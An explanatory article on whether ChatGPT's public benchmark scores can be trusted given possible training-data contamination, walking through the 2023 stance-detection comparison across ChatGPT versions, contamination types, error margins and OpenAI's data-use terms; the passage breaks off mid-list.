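# Can ChatGPT's Public Benchmark Results Be Trusted If It May Have Seen the Test Data?

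## What does it mean for test data to contaminate a chatbot's score?

Benchmark contamination occurs when the questions on a test, or their answers, are in the text used to train the AI system being tested. The system may then score well because it memorized the test, not because it is skilled at the task. Contamination is hard to confirm or rule out in ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Researchers regularly score ChatGPT on test sets that anyone can download, and OpenAI does not let outsiders inspect its training data.

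A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, called labels, that researchers use to compare models. One benchmark might contain a thousand physics exam questions, and another a thousand social media posts, each labeled with the opinion it expresses. The tester gives the model every question, checks its replies against the labels and reports a score, often the percentage it got right. Because everyone uses the same questions, researchers can compare scores from different laboratories. But questions that are available to everyone can also end up in the next model's training data.

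Machine learning researchers have long kept training data and test data apart so that a model can't score well just by memorizing answers. A program that stored every training example in a table and looked up the answers would score 100% on those examples and fail on everything else. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard practice as drawing the training and test sets from the same kind of material with no item in common. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) describes this separation as among the most fundamental principles of the field.

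A benchmark score of 80% could mean one of two things, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave separate names in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the particular questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the larger population of similar questions. People who quote a score usually care about the second, because the benchmark's own questions already have answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) works out the statistics behind the distinction and puts wider margins of error on generalized accuracy, since the questions in a benchmark are only a sample. If a chatbot gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, chance in which questions were included gives a margin of about 2.5 points either way. Contamination is a different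 sort of error that pushes the score up. The usual margin of error doesn't include it, and a longer test doesn't reduce it if the extra questions leaked too.

### How OpenAI built ChatGPT, and what outsiders cannot see

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI built the first version in four steps, the last three of which OpenAI (2022) described in its launch post:

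1. In pretraining, a model learned to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it from the web. The base of the first ChatGPT was a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022.
2. Human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with model-written suggestions to help them. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate these demonstrations.
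3. OpenAI took messages that the model had written, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them by quality. The rankings served to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a number for how well people would rate it.
4. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot produced replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot towards replies with higher scores. OpenAI went through this process several times.

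Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Test material can enter at either stage. The pretraining corpus may include a web page that reprints a benchmark, and post-training may use questions that users have typed in. OpenAI's launch post describes the trainers and their rankings in some detail but does not describe the pretraining text.

That makes ChatGPT a closed model, one whose training data and weights outsiders cannot inspect. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's replies. Ravaut and colleagues sort access to a model into three grades. With white-box access, a researcher has the weights. With gray-box access, the researcher lacks the weights but can see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next piece of text. With black-box access, the researcher sees only the text of the reply. Most closed systems, including GPT-4,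 allow only black-box access. Aiyappa and colleagues point out that OpenAI also left out of GPT-4's technical report how it built the model's dataset, citing competition and safety.

Providers often publish a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data. If the date is right, a benchmark published later cannot have leaked into training. But *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) observes that outsiders have only the provider's word for it. Post-training makes the cutoff even less certain. The base model for ChatGPT was complete in early 2022, but OpenAI updated the chatbot on 15 December 2022 and on 9 and 30 January 2023, and any of those updates could have brought in newer text.

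ChatGPT is also not a single model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 11 March. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* state that paying subscribers began to receive GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026, with GPT-6 Luna to follow for free users a day later, while the "Pro" reasoning option stayed on GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT therefore used three models that week. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained all three with similar methods, but their training text may still differ. By 24 November, OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for ordinary chat, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026).

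A score for "ChatGPT" therefore means little without a model name and a date, and evidence that one of these models trained on a test does not necessarily apply to the next. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to training data. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spends reasoning before it answers. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. Anyone who tested that setting in December and again in late January could have found a different score without any new training.

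### What can leak

An invented question can illustrate the forms of contamination. Suppose a forecasting benchmark from May 2024 contains this item: "Nineteen wedding guests in Port Ellery had a slow pulse and felt dizzy within two hours of the meal. Which food will the laboratory name as the cause: the oysters, the rice salad or the wild honey?" The laboratory reports in September, and the benchmark's makers add the label, "the wild honey".

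If OpenAI trains on a web page that reprints a test question with its label, the model can learn the pair and repeat the answer. A page with only the question gives the model no answer to copy, and Aiyappa and colleagues, who take this distinction from Dodge and colleagues (2021), regard such exposure as the smaller worry. They do not dismiss it, because earlier experiments had found that text from the same domain can improve a model's performance on a task even without the correct labels. Post-training may also supply the missing label. For example, someone might type the wedding question into ChatGPT, OpenAI might later pick that question for its trainers, and a trainer might rank the reply "wild honey" first. The question and correct answer would then enter training together, even if nobody had leaked the answer file. Aiyappa and colleagues had no evidence that this had happened with any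 benchmark, but they argued that nobody outside OpenAI could rule it out.

Either kind of exposure undercuts the claim that a test was zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples and the model had no training on the task. Zero-shot tests are popular because they need almost no labelled data. But if the model's training data included labelled items from the benchmark, the model has been trained on the task, even if the tester didn't intend it.

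A reworded copy of a test question, such as "Guests fell ill soon after a wedding meal and their hearts slowed; was it the oysters, the rice or the honey?", would help a model just as much as an exact copy. Developers often look for leaks by searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test, but Ravaut and colleagues describe how these searches miss this kind of rewording.

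Contamination usually means that the training data contains test questions, answers or close variants of them. Angulo and colleagues proposed a wider classification in August 2026. They include any route by which information about the answer reaches the model, other than through the ability the tester claims to measure, and they group the routes by the precaution that would prevent each one.

| Type | What reaches the model | In the wedding example | What closes the route |
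|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | A web page with the question, exact or reworded, with or without its label | Keeping the test private; removing copies from the training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the question | The health office's bulletin from May, which mentions that inspectors suspect the honey | Checking where the source material has appeared; questions that combine several sources |
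| Temporal | The outcome | News reports of the laboratory's finding in September | Questions whose outcome is still unknown at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | The pattern | Hundreds of other outbreak puzzles in which a slow pulse points to honey | Altered or newly generated questions, with a comparison of the scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | A web search in the middle of the test that turns up the finding | Cutting network access; reading the record of what the model did |

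Angulo and colleagues classify an exposure as direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. A reworded or translated copy therefore counts as direct. The bulletin and the September news do not, because both would be on the web even if the benchmark's makers had never published it. This rule leads to their main claim that a private test set prevents direct exposure but not the other four types.

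The distributional type is the most open to dispute, because it seems odd to call practice on similar problems contamination when people learn that way and much of training serves the same purpose. For Angulo and colleagues, whether it counts as contamination depends on what the tester claims. If the claim is that a model can reason out the cause of an outbreak, a high score doesn't support it when the model has only learned to link slow pulses with honey. They propose that the tester choose a set of harmless changes before scoring (other names, other numbers, an irrelevant clause) and publish the scores on both the original and the altered questions. They treat a gap too large to be chance as evidence of contamination, but not proof.

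Acquired contamination happens during a particular run of a test, not during training. The same model's score on the same benchmark may be clean with web access off and contaminated with it on. This matters for ChatGPT in 2026 because it can search the web.

A tester of a closed model often cannot check for direct, derivative or temporal contamination. Angulo and colleagues recommend that the tester then write "unknown" beside the score, so that readers at least know the tester considered contamination but could not check for it.

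### One score, two unknowns

Exposure is the fact that a model trained on some test material, whether or not its score changed. Inflation is the part of the score that is due to exposure and would vanish on equivalent unseen questions. The two belong together in a simple sum:

score = performance on equivalent unseen questions + inflation

The tester observes only the left side. A score of 85% could have come from a model that would get 85% on fresh questions and gained nothing from exposure, or equally from one that would get 70% and gained 15 points. Angulo and colleagues compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key.

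A little algebra shows what further information would help. Let *e* be the share of the benchmark's questions that leaked, *p* the model's success rate on questions it has not trained on, and *q* its success rate on the leaked ones. Assume that the leaked questions are no easier or harder than the rest. Then

score = (1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × *q* = *p* + *e* × (*q* − *p*)

The last term is the inflation. It is zero if nothing leaked or if *q* equals *p*, which happens when training left no usable trace of the leaked questions. So proving that a chatbot was exposed to test questions doesn't prove that its score is inflated.

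The formula also sets a minimum for the model's real performance, *p*, because *q* cannot exceed 100%. If a model scores 85% and a tenth of the questions leaked, *p* must be at least 83%. If half of them leaked, the minimum drops to 70%. If 85% or more leaked, the minimum is zero, since the model could get that score from memory alone. Researchers can estimate *e* for a model with an open training corpus by searching the corpus for the test questions, but outsiders cannot do this for ChatGPT, so they cannot tell which minimum applies.

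An inflated score can still reflect ability. A model that scores 85% with five points of inflation is better at the task than one that scores 60% with none. But gaps between leading models are often much smaller, so their ranking is reliable only if inflation raises every score by the same amount. Angulo and colleagues cite research which found that inflation varies with model size.

Early in 2023, Aiyappa and colleagues found that newer versions of ChatGPT scored higher than the launch version on a public test of whether tweets are for or against a given target. The rise could have come from improvements to the model or from test data leaking into its training data.

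## What did the 2023 stance-detection study of ChatGPT find, and what does it prove?

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Zhang, Ding and Jing gave it tweets from two public benchmarks and asked which side each tweet was on. Their paper, *How would Stance Detection Techniques Evolve after the Launch of ChatGPT?* (2022), reported that ChatGPT matched or beat the best earlier models without any training on the task. Aiyappa and colleagues suspected that this experiment might have made the benchmarks unreliable for testing later versions, since tweets typed into ChatGPT could end up in those versions' training data. Early in 2023, they gave the same tweets to two newer versions and compared the scores.

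### The task and the tweets

Stance detection means working out from a text whether its author is for or against a given target, such as a politician or a policy, which the text need not mention. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican lineup. If the target is Donald Trump, the right answer is "against", although the tweet is positive in tone and never names him. Political scientists use stance detection to gauge opinion from more posts than anyone could read.

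Mohammad and colleagues built their benchmark for SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing. They collected tweets that ended in a hashtag suggesting a stance, such as #HillNo for opponents of Hillary Clinton, and deleted the hashtag. At least eight people then judged each tweet, and the organizers kept those on which at least 60% agreed. This left 4,870 tweets about six targets, each labeled "favor", "against" or "neither". For most targets, the competitors' systems were trained on the oldest 70% of the tweets and tested on the newest 30%. Aiyappa and colleagues followed Zhang and colleagues in using three of the targets: Hillary Clinton (295 test tweets), the feminist movement (285) and the legalization of abortion (280), for a total of 860.

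The other benchmark, P-Stance, uses tweets from the 2020 US presidential election. Li, Sosea and colleagues (2021) collected 21,574 tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. The only labels are "favor" and "against", because the annotators had trouble agreeing on which tweets took no side and Li and colleagues left those tweets out. They count 2,176 tweets in the test portion, of which Aiyappa and colleagues report using 2,157.

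### Micro-F and macro-F

Most tweets in the SemEval set are against their target, so a program that always answered "against" would often be right. Researchers therefore use an F-score, which combines two quantities for each label. Precision (P) is the share of the model's "favor" answers that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of the tweets labeled "favor" that the model finds. The F-score for "favor" is then

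F = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

and the F-score for "against" works the same way. Suppose a model judges 100 invented tweets as follows:

| Label | Model answers "favor" | Model answers "against" | Model answers "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor (20 tweets) | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Against (60 tweets) | 4 | 54 | 2 |
| Neither (20 tweets) | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The model answers "favor" 24 times and is right 12 times, so its precision is 50%. It finds 12 of the 20 favorable tweets, so its recall is 60%. Its F-score for "favor" is therefore 54.5%. For "against", precision and recall are both 90%, so the F-score is also 90%.

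Macro-F is the average of these two scores, here 72.3. Micro-F pools the counts for both labels before computing a single F. This gives a higher score, 80.5, because the many easy "against" tweets outweigh the few "favor" ones. The two measures don't score the "neither" label separately, but mistakes on those tweets still count. For example, the model called eight neutral tweets favorable, which lowered its precision. The SemEval competition used macro-F.

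The choice matters for these tweets because only about 45 of the 295 Clinton tweets are favorable, yet they determine half of the macro-F for that target. Changing a handful of answers can move that score by several points.

### How the group ran the comparison

Zhang and colleagues posted their paper on 30 December 2022. Aiyappa and colleagues inferred that Zhang's team had used either the 30 November launch version of ChatGPT or the 15 December update, and called it V1. They took V1's scores from the paper and did not test it themselves.

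For the newer versions, they used the same prompt as Zhang and colleagues, as far as they could tell. It contained the tweet, a question about the sentence's attitude to the target, and an instruction to select from "favor, against or neutral". They dropped the neutral option for P-Stance. The prompt did not include the correct label, so if Zhang and colleagues' queries did enter OpenAI's training data, they did not supply the answers.

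OpenAI offered no programming interface for ChatGPT at the time, so the researchers typed the 860 SemEval tweets by hand into the 30 January 2023 version. The limit was about 40 tweets an hour, which meant more than 21 hours of querying. OpenAI had replaced that version by the time they decided to add P-Stance, so the January version has no P-Stance score. They then used an open-source tool to submit both sets of tweets automatically to the 13 February version, on the paid ChatGPT Plus plan.

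### The scores

On the SemEval tweets both newer versions scored higher than V1, and the January version scored highest. Each cell gives micro-F and then macro-F.

| Version | Clinton | Feminist movement | Abortion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (Nov. or Dec. 2022) | 79.5 / 78.0 | 68.4 / 72.6 | 58.2 / 59.3 | 68.70 / 69.97 |
| 30 January 2023 | 87.83 / 86.9 | 83.22 / 80.79 | 72.43 / 68.33 | 81.16 / 78.67 |
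| 13 February 2023 (Plus) | 82.9 / 81.87 | 75.94 / 71.96 | 65.56 / 61.74 | 74.80 / 71.86 |

On P-Stance almost nothing changed:

| Version | Trump | Biden | Sanders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (Nov. or Dec. 2022) | 82.8 / 83.2 | 82.3 / 82.0 | 79.4 / 79.4 | 81.50 / 81.53 |
| 13 February 2023 (Plus) | 83.76 / 83.09 | 83.07 / 82.69 | 79.7 / 79.6 | 82.18 / 81.79 |

The averages are simple means over the three targets. The SemEval average rises by 12.46 points on micro-F and 8.71 on macro-F from V1 to January, and by 6.10 and 1.89 from V1 to February. The P-Stance average rises by 0.68 on micro-F and 0.26 on macro-F. In their text, Aiyappa and colleagues report 8.6 for the January macro-F gain and 0.74 for the P-Stance micro-F gain. These figures differ slightly from their tables, but not enough to affect any conclusion.

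### How much of this could be chance?

The group could ask each question only once, so they could not measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and they published no margins of error. A rough estimate is possible if F is treated as though it were the share of correct answers. With about 287 tweets per target and a score near 75%, the standard error of one score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 287) ≈ 2.6 points

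The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 3.6 points, so the 95% margin for a single target is roughly 7 points either way. The margin shrinks to about 4 points for the average over all 860 tweets, and to a little over 2 for the 2,157 P-Stance tweets.

| Change in the average | Micro-F | Macro-F | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval, V1 to January | +12.46 | +8.71 | ±4 |
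| SemEval, V1 to February | +6.10 | +1.89 | ±4 |
| SemEval, January to February | −6.36 | −6.82 | ±4 |
| P-Stance, V1 to February | +0.68 | +0.26 | ±2 |

The January gains are larger than chance would readily produce, both on average and for each target. The February gain is larger than the margin of error on micro-F but well below it on macro-F. The February micro-F gains on feminism (7.5 points) and abortion (7.4) are about equal to the margin for a single target. The P-Stance changes are indistinguishable from zero.

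This margin is too wide in one respect, because all versions judged the same tweets. A tweet that is hard for one version is probably hard for the next, so some of the luck in the choice of tweets cancels out. The margin is also too narrow in another respect, because macro-F depends heavily on the 45 to 58 favorable tweets per target, which makes it noisier than a plain percentage. Chance would not explain the January gain even after either correction, but a leak is only one of several other possible explanations.

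### What else could have raised the scores?

Another obvious explanation is that OpenAI had improved the model, and Aiyappa and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. As a reason for doubt, they note that the updates mainly aimed to curb problematic behavior and that users had complained ChatGPT was becoming less impressive. They call this evidence largely anecdotal. It is also weak, because training ChatGPT to keep to the options in a prompt would raise its score on this test even if it were no better at interpreting tweets.

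The group also changed how they collected the answers. In January they entered many tweets in the same chat, where ChatGPT had access to its earlier answers. In February their tool opened a new chat for every tweet. They cite Kocoń and colleagues (2023), who found that using separate chats made no significant difference, though on another dataset.

The drop between January and February suggests that some such difference may have mattered here. Aiyappa and colleagues understood the February updates to affect speed, capacity and the new subscription plan, but not the model itself. Yet the average fell by more than six points. If the model was the same, the way they collected the answers, together with chance, can move the average by that much, which is half of the January gain on micro-F and more than three quarters of it on macro-F. If the model did change, the group suggests that OpenAI may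 have made the February version more diplomatic, or that further training may have made it forget things it had learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

The F-scores could also depend on how people interpreted ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT often replied with a paragraph, and someone had to decide which label fit. In the January sessions, replies began long and shrank to single words as the hourly limit approached. Zhang and colleagues describe cases in which ChatGPT gave no stance and explained that the tweet did not mention the target. One reader might count such a reply as "neutral" and another might leave it out, which would produce different F-scores from the same replies. Zhang and colleagues read the V1 answers, and Aiyappa and colleagues read the rest.

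#### Doubts about the V1 scores

The V1 scores are the weakest part of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues report two scores for each target, "F1-avg" and "F1-m". They define F1-avg as the average of the F-scores for "favor" and "against", and F1-m as the macro-F score. Aiyappa and colleagues point out that these definitions should give the same number, but the reported scores differ. They asked for clarification and meanwhile assumed that F1-m was micro-F and F1-avg was macro-F.

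F1-m might instead be an average over all three labels, including "neutral". That could explain the gap on SemEval, but not the one on P-Stance, which has only two labels. If F1-m is anything other than micro-F, the gains of 12.46 and 6.10 points come from comparing two different measures and mean little. The macro gains, 8.71 and 1.89, are safer to rely on.

Even these gains depend on a baseline figure that changed. For the feminist movement, Aiyappa and colleagues list a V1 macro-F of 72.6, while an updated version of Zhang and colleagues' paper prints 69.0. Its text still claims an average lead of 16.6 points over the best rival system, which is correct only with 72.6; with 69.0, the lead would be 15.4. With 69.0 as the baseline, the macro gains become 9.91 points for January and 3.09 for February.

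A footnote in the updated version attributes the new results to "GPT-3.5-0301", a name that suggests a snapshot from 1 March 2023, later than either version Aiyappa and colleagues tested. But 11 of the 12 figures they had copied for V1 are unchanged in the update. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues reran only part of the experiment, or the footnote is too broad. If it were accurate for every figure, the March model would have scored about the same as V1, and the rise that Aiyappa and colleagues saw in January would have disappeared within weeks.

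The exact prompt is also uncertain. Aiyappa and colleagues found that the wording in the body of Zhang and colleagues' paper differed from the wording in its screenshots, and used the version in the screenshots. Small changes in wording can change the results substantially. In *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL*, Aiyappa, Senthilmani and colleagues (2024) gave the same tweets to an open model from Google. On the feminist movement, the model averaged 65.2 when asked for the "attitude" of the tweet (positive, negative or neutral) and 56.6 when asked for its "stance" (favor, against or neutral). ChatGPT may be less sensitive to wording than this older model, but nobody measured its sensitivity in the versions at issue.

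#### Labels that were online before ChatGPT existed

The comparison also assumes that V1 had not been trained on the tweets, or had been trained on fewer of them than its successors. There is little reason to assume this, because both sets of labels were online before ChatGPT's base model finished training in early 2022. The SemEval competition ran from 11 to 18 January 2016, and the organizers promised on its *Task 6* page to release the correct labels within a week or two of its end. Mohammad and colleagues made all the data available on the task website, and Li and colleagues released P-Stance publicly in 2021.

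Those files would have been a more direct leak than Zhang and colleagues' queries because they contain the answers, and V1 would already have had them. Aiyappa and colleagues raise this possibility because the training data of earlier OpenAI models had a documented overlap with some test sets. A before-and-after comparison can detect only what changed between the two dates, so the study would miss any inflation already present in V1's score.

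ChatGPT probably did not memorize all the labels for the abortion tweets. V1 got a macro-F of 59.3 on them, and even the January version scored only 68.3. A model that had memorized the label file and could use it would have scored far higher. Partial exposure to the test data remains possible for every target.

### Why did P-Stance barely move?

Zhang and colleagues had submitted tweets from both benchmarks to ChatGPT. If their queries had caused the rise on SemEval, scores on P-Stance should have risen too, but they did not. This is weak evidence against a leak.

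Part of the contrast between the SemEval and P-Stance results comes from comparing different versions of ChatGPT. The large SemEval gain came from the January version, which was not tested on P-Stance. The February version's macro gains were 1.89 points on SemEval and 0.26 on P-Stance, both within the margin of error.

V1 also had less room to improve on P-Stance. It already scored about 81.5, slightly above the 80.53 of the best model Li and colleagues had trained on the dataset before they added unlabeled tweets. It still had some room, since the 2024 FlanT5 study lists a later specialized model at around 89 on Trump and Biden. The missing "neutral" option could matter too. If an update made ChatGPT less likely to call a tweet neutral, or more accurate when it did, that would change its SemEval score but have little effect on P-Stance, where it had to pick a side.

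It is tempting to use P-Stance as a control. Economists have a standard method for this kind of problem, called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a group that received some treatment, measure the change over the same period in a group that did not, and subtract one from the other. Whatever affected both groups equally drops out. Here the "treatment" would be exposure to the tweets, and general improvements to ChatGPT would drop out:

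(rise on SemEval) − (rise on P-Stance)

For the February version this gives 6.10 − 0.68 = 5.42 points on micro-F and 1.89 − 0.26 = 1.63 on macro-F. But neither number estimates inflation. Each rise has two parts, a genuine gain in ability and a gain from exposure, so the subtraction actually yields

(genuine gain on SemEval − genuine gain on P-Stance) + (exposure gain on SemEval − exposure gain on P-Stance)

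The subtraction isolates the exposure gain on SemEval only if the genuine gains on both benchmarks were equal and P-Stance had no exposure gain. The different starting scores and the neutral option are reasons to doubt that the genuine gains were equal. P-Stance was also exposed, because Zhang and colleagues had typed it into ChatGPT and its labels were on the web. If exposure had added five points to both benchmarks, the subtraction would cancel them and put the leak at zero.

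A usable control would have required V1 and the later versions to judge the same batch of tweets, on the same three targets and labeled by the same procedure, but never published or typed into ChatGPT. Nobody had such a batch ready in December 2022, and the test can't be run on V1 now because OpenAI does not keep old versions of ChatGPT available. Researchers have since looked for similar controls elsewhere, for example by comparing a model's results on questions from before and after its training cutoff.

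### What a rise in the score can establish

This is a general problem that Bayes' rule can quantify. The rule calculates the probability of a leak, given that the score rose, from how likely a leak seemed beforehand, how likely such a rise would be with a leak, and how likely it would be without one.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose someone starts with a 0.3 probability that the tweets leaked into training between December and January. Suppose that a rise like the one in January would occur with probability 0.6 after a leak, and with probability 0.3 without one, because OpenAI was improving the model anyway and the two teams worked differently. Then

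P(leak, given the rise) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 0.46

The rise increases the probability of a leak from 0.3 to 0.46, which is still slightly less likely than not. Someone who started at 0.05, because a few thousand queries are a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT's users type, would end up at about 0.1.

The result depends on the ratio between the probability of such a rise with a leak and without one, here 0.6 to 0.3, or two to one. To raise the probability of a leak from 0.3 to 0.95, the ratio would have to be about 44 to one. Such a rise would then almost never happen without a leak, which is not believable for a product under constant development. Testing more tweets would not help much either. It would make it more certain that the score rose, but would not show why, because OpenAI's improvements would raise the score on a million tweets as well as on 860.

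The same example shows what a flat score would have meant. With a leak, the chance of no such rise is 0.4, and without one it is 0.7, so

P(leak, given no rise) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.61 ≈ 0.20

The probability of a leak falls from 0.3 to 0.2, which is some reassurance but a long way from a clean bill of health.

A leak can leave the score flat in several ways. The model may have trained on the tweets and retained nothing useful. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that contamination can inflate scores, but that models do not always do better on the contaminated part of a test than on the clean part. Exposure might also raise the score while an unrelated update lowers it, and the drop of more than six points from January to February suggests that the changes hidden this way could be large. Or both versions may have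 trained on the same leaked file, in which case the leak would not change the score between them.

Or the effect may be too small to detect. If a tenth of the SemEval tweets leaked, and the model got 95% of those right and 70% of the others, leakage would inflate the score by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points, which is within the four-point margin for the whole set.

### The authors' verdict, and a test on an open model

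Aiyappa and colleagues call their analysis illustrative and state as its most critical limitation that the result "cannot prove nor disprove" a leak, or whether a leak affected ChatGPT's evaluation. Their main point is about the burden of proof, since nobody outside OpenAI can check a claim that a ChatGPT score is zero-shot. This point doesn't depend on a rise in the score, only on a plausible route by which the tweets could have entered the training data, and Zhang and colleagues' published experiment provided one. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) surveys other papers that also sent test data to ChatGPT.

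The paper ends with three recommendations to developers:

1. Pay closer attention to the training data, and document possible contamination.
2. Create ways for others to examine the training data and the models for leaks.
3. Build systems that keep test material typed in by users out of training.

The third would have dealt with the leak that prompted the study, but only the first two address labels that were already on the web.

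For its 2024 study, the group replaced ChatGPT with FlanT5-XXL, an open Google model with 11 billion parameters. It chose this model partly because outsiders can search its training data, which they cannot do for ChatGPT. The pretraining text dates from April 2019, before the P-Stance tweets were written. For SemEval, the group searched the text for lines that matched the tweets and for #SemST, a hashtag that appears on every tweet in the dataset. It found neither, though it did find the web page with the competition's call for submissions. The group acknowledges that this is not complete proof, and a copy in a different format could have escaped the search.

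FlanT5-XXL, with its best overall prompt for the SemEval task, scored a macro-F of 82.1 on Clinton, 64.5 on the feminist movement and 65.7 on abortion. Its average of 70.7 is between those of V1 and the February version of ChatGPT. On P-Stance, its best prompts scored slightly higher than V1 did. A model can therefore reach the level of V1 or the February version with no sign of the test tweets in its training data, so scores at that level are no reason to suspect a leak. This argument doesn't cover the January average of 78.7, because no single prompt brought FlanT5-XXL close to it on these three targets. ChatGPT may simply have been the stronger model by then.

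The comparison favors FlanT5-XXL in two ways. First, the group tried 54 combinations of question and instruction with it and picked the best ones by their scores on the test itself, whereas ChatGPT got one prompt. Second, FlanT5-XXL's later training had included other stance-detection tasks, among them debate arguments labeled for or against a topic and Spanish and Catalan tweets about Catalan independence. The group still calls the setting "truly zero-shot" because none of these tasks used English tweets. It knew about the earlier tasks only because Google had published what it trained the model on.

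## How could ChatGPT have seen the test data?

OpenAI has not published a list of ChatGPT's training sources like the one Google released for FlanT5-XXL. Its help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives only broad categories: public internet content, information from partner companies, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Any of these could contain test data. For GPT-4, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2023, the company has confirmed that the training data included some benchmark material by accident and some on purpose. For the other routes, the evidence is indirect or comes from other developers' models.

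### Web pages and other collected text

A web crawler collecting pretraining data can pick up a benchmark in several forms. The benchmark's makers often post the whole file, including the labels, on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Papers about the benchmark print sample questions with their answers, and people post worked solutions to exam and programming problems on forums. OpenAI confirms that it may train on public web pages, blogs and forums. It filters out some material, and its examples are hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that collect personal information. The examples don't include benchmark files, though OpenAI may filter them too. It also removes duplicates, but that would normally leave one copy of a benchmark.

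OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had inadvertently mixed parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tasks, into GPT-4's training data. It therefore left BIG-bench out of the reported results. The footnote does not explain how the material got in, but a web crawl is the most likely route.

Some open models from other developers have copied far more. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not gone through post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing after it had answered, and compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, including any answer options and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of the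 problems in HumanEval, a Python programming benchmark, and 80.1% of those in GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%, respectively.

In one run, the ERNIE model solved HumanEval problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, including the original's misspelling "examble". Solutions scattered across forums would rarely keep that order, so the model probably trained on the benchmark file itself. The experiment can't show whether Baidu added the file deliberately or a crawler picked it up. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the base models behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not release them.

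Test material can also come from private data, such as the text OpenAI licenses from other companies. In July 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released Grok 4.5, a model it trained with SpaceXAI. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it had accidentally trained the model on an earlier snapshot of its codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on the company's benchmark, CursorBench.

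### Benchmark training sets added on purpose

Many benchmarks have a training set, which developers can use to train their models, and a test set for scoring them. To improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, OpenAI included parts of the training sets from GSM8K and MATH, a benchmark of harder problems, in the model's pretraining data. These made up a tiny fraction of the training text. OpenAI held back some of the examples, so any particular one may not have been included.

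A benchmark's training set is meant for training models, and using it is not contamination in the usual sense, because the test consists of different questions. OpenAI reports that it checked that GSM8K's test set was not in the training data, although a table in the same report estimates an overlap of about 1%. In Angulo and colleagues' classification, using the training set would count as distributional exposure, since it exposes the model to the pattern of the questions.

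Still, some of the 35-point gap between GPT-4 (92.0%) and GPT-3.5 (57.1%) on GSM8K may come from practice on very similar problems rather than from better general reasoning. OpenAI recommends treating the 92.0% as somewhere between the score of a model that knows the task only from a few examples in the prompt and the score of one tuned for the benchmark.

This disclosure covers only GPT-4. It leaves open which training sets OpenAI used for the models now in ChatGPT.

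### Test questions typed into ChatGPT

Researchers who test ChatGPT through its chat window send the questions to OpenAI, along with instructions for the task. If OpenAI trains on those chats, the questions become part of the training data, either in post-training or in further pretraining. Whether OpenAI's terms allow this depends on when the researchers ran the test and which product they used.

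#### What OpenAI's terms allow

Besides the chat window, OpenAI offers an API, which lets software send questions automatically. At first, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on data from both. On 1 March 2023, it opened ChatGPT's model to API customers and announced in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that it no longer trained on API data unless the customer opted in. Gizmodo reported at the time that data from before that date may already have gone into OpenAI's models.

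OpenAI could train on users' chats with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2023 it gave users a setting to keep their conversations out of training, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). Zhang and colleagues and Aiyappa and colleagues had both entered their tweets before then.

The rules in 2026 follow the same division. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. It does not train on data from business customers or the API by default. Two exceptions matter to anyone running a benchmark:

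- If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.
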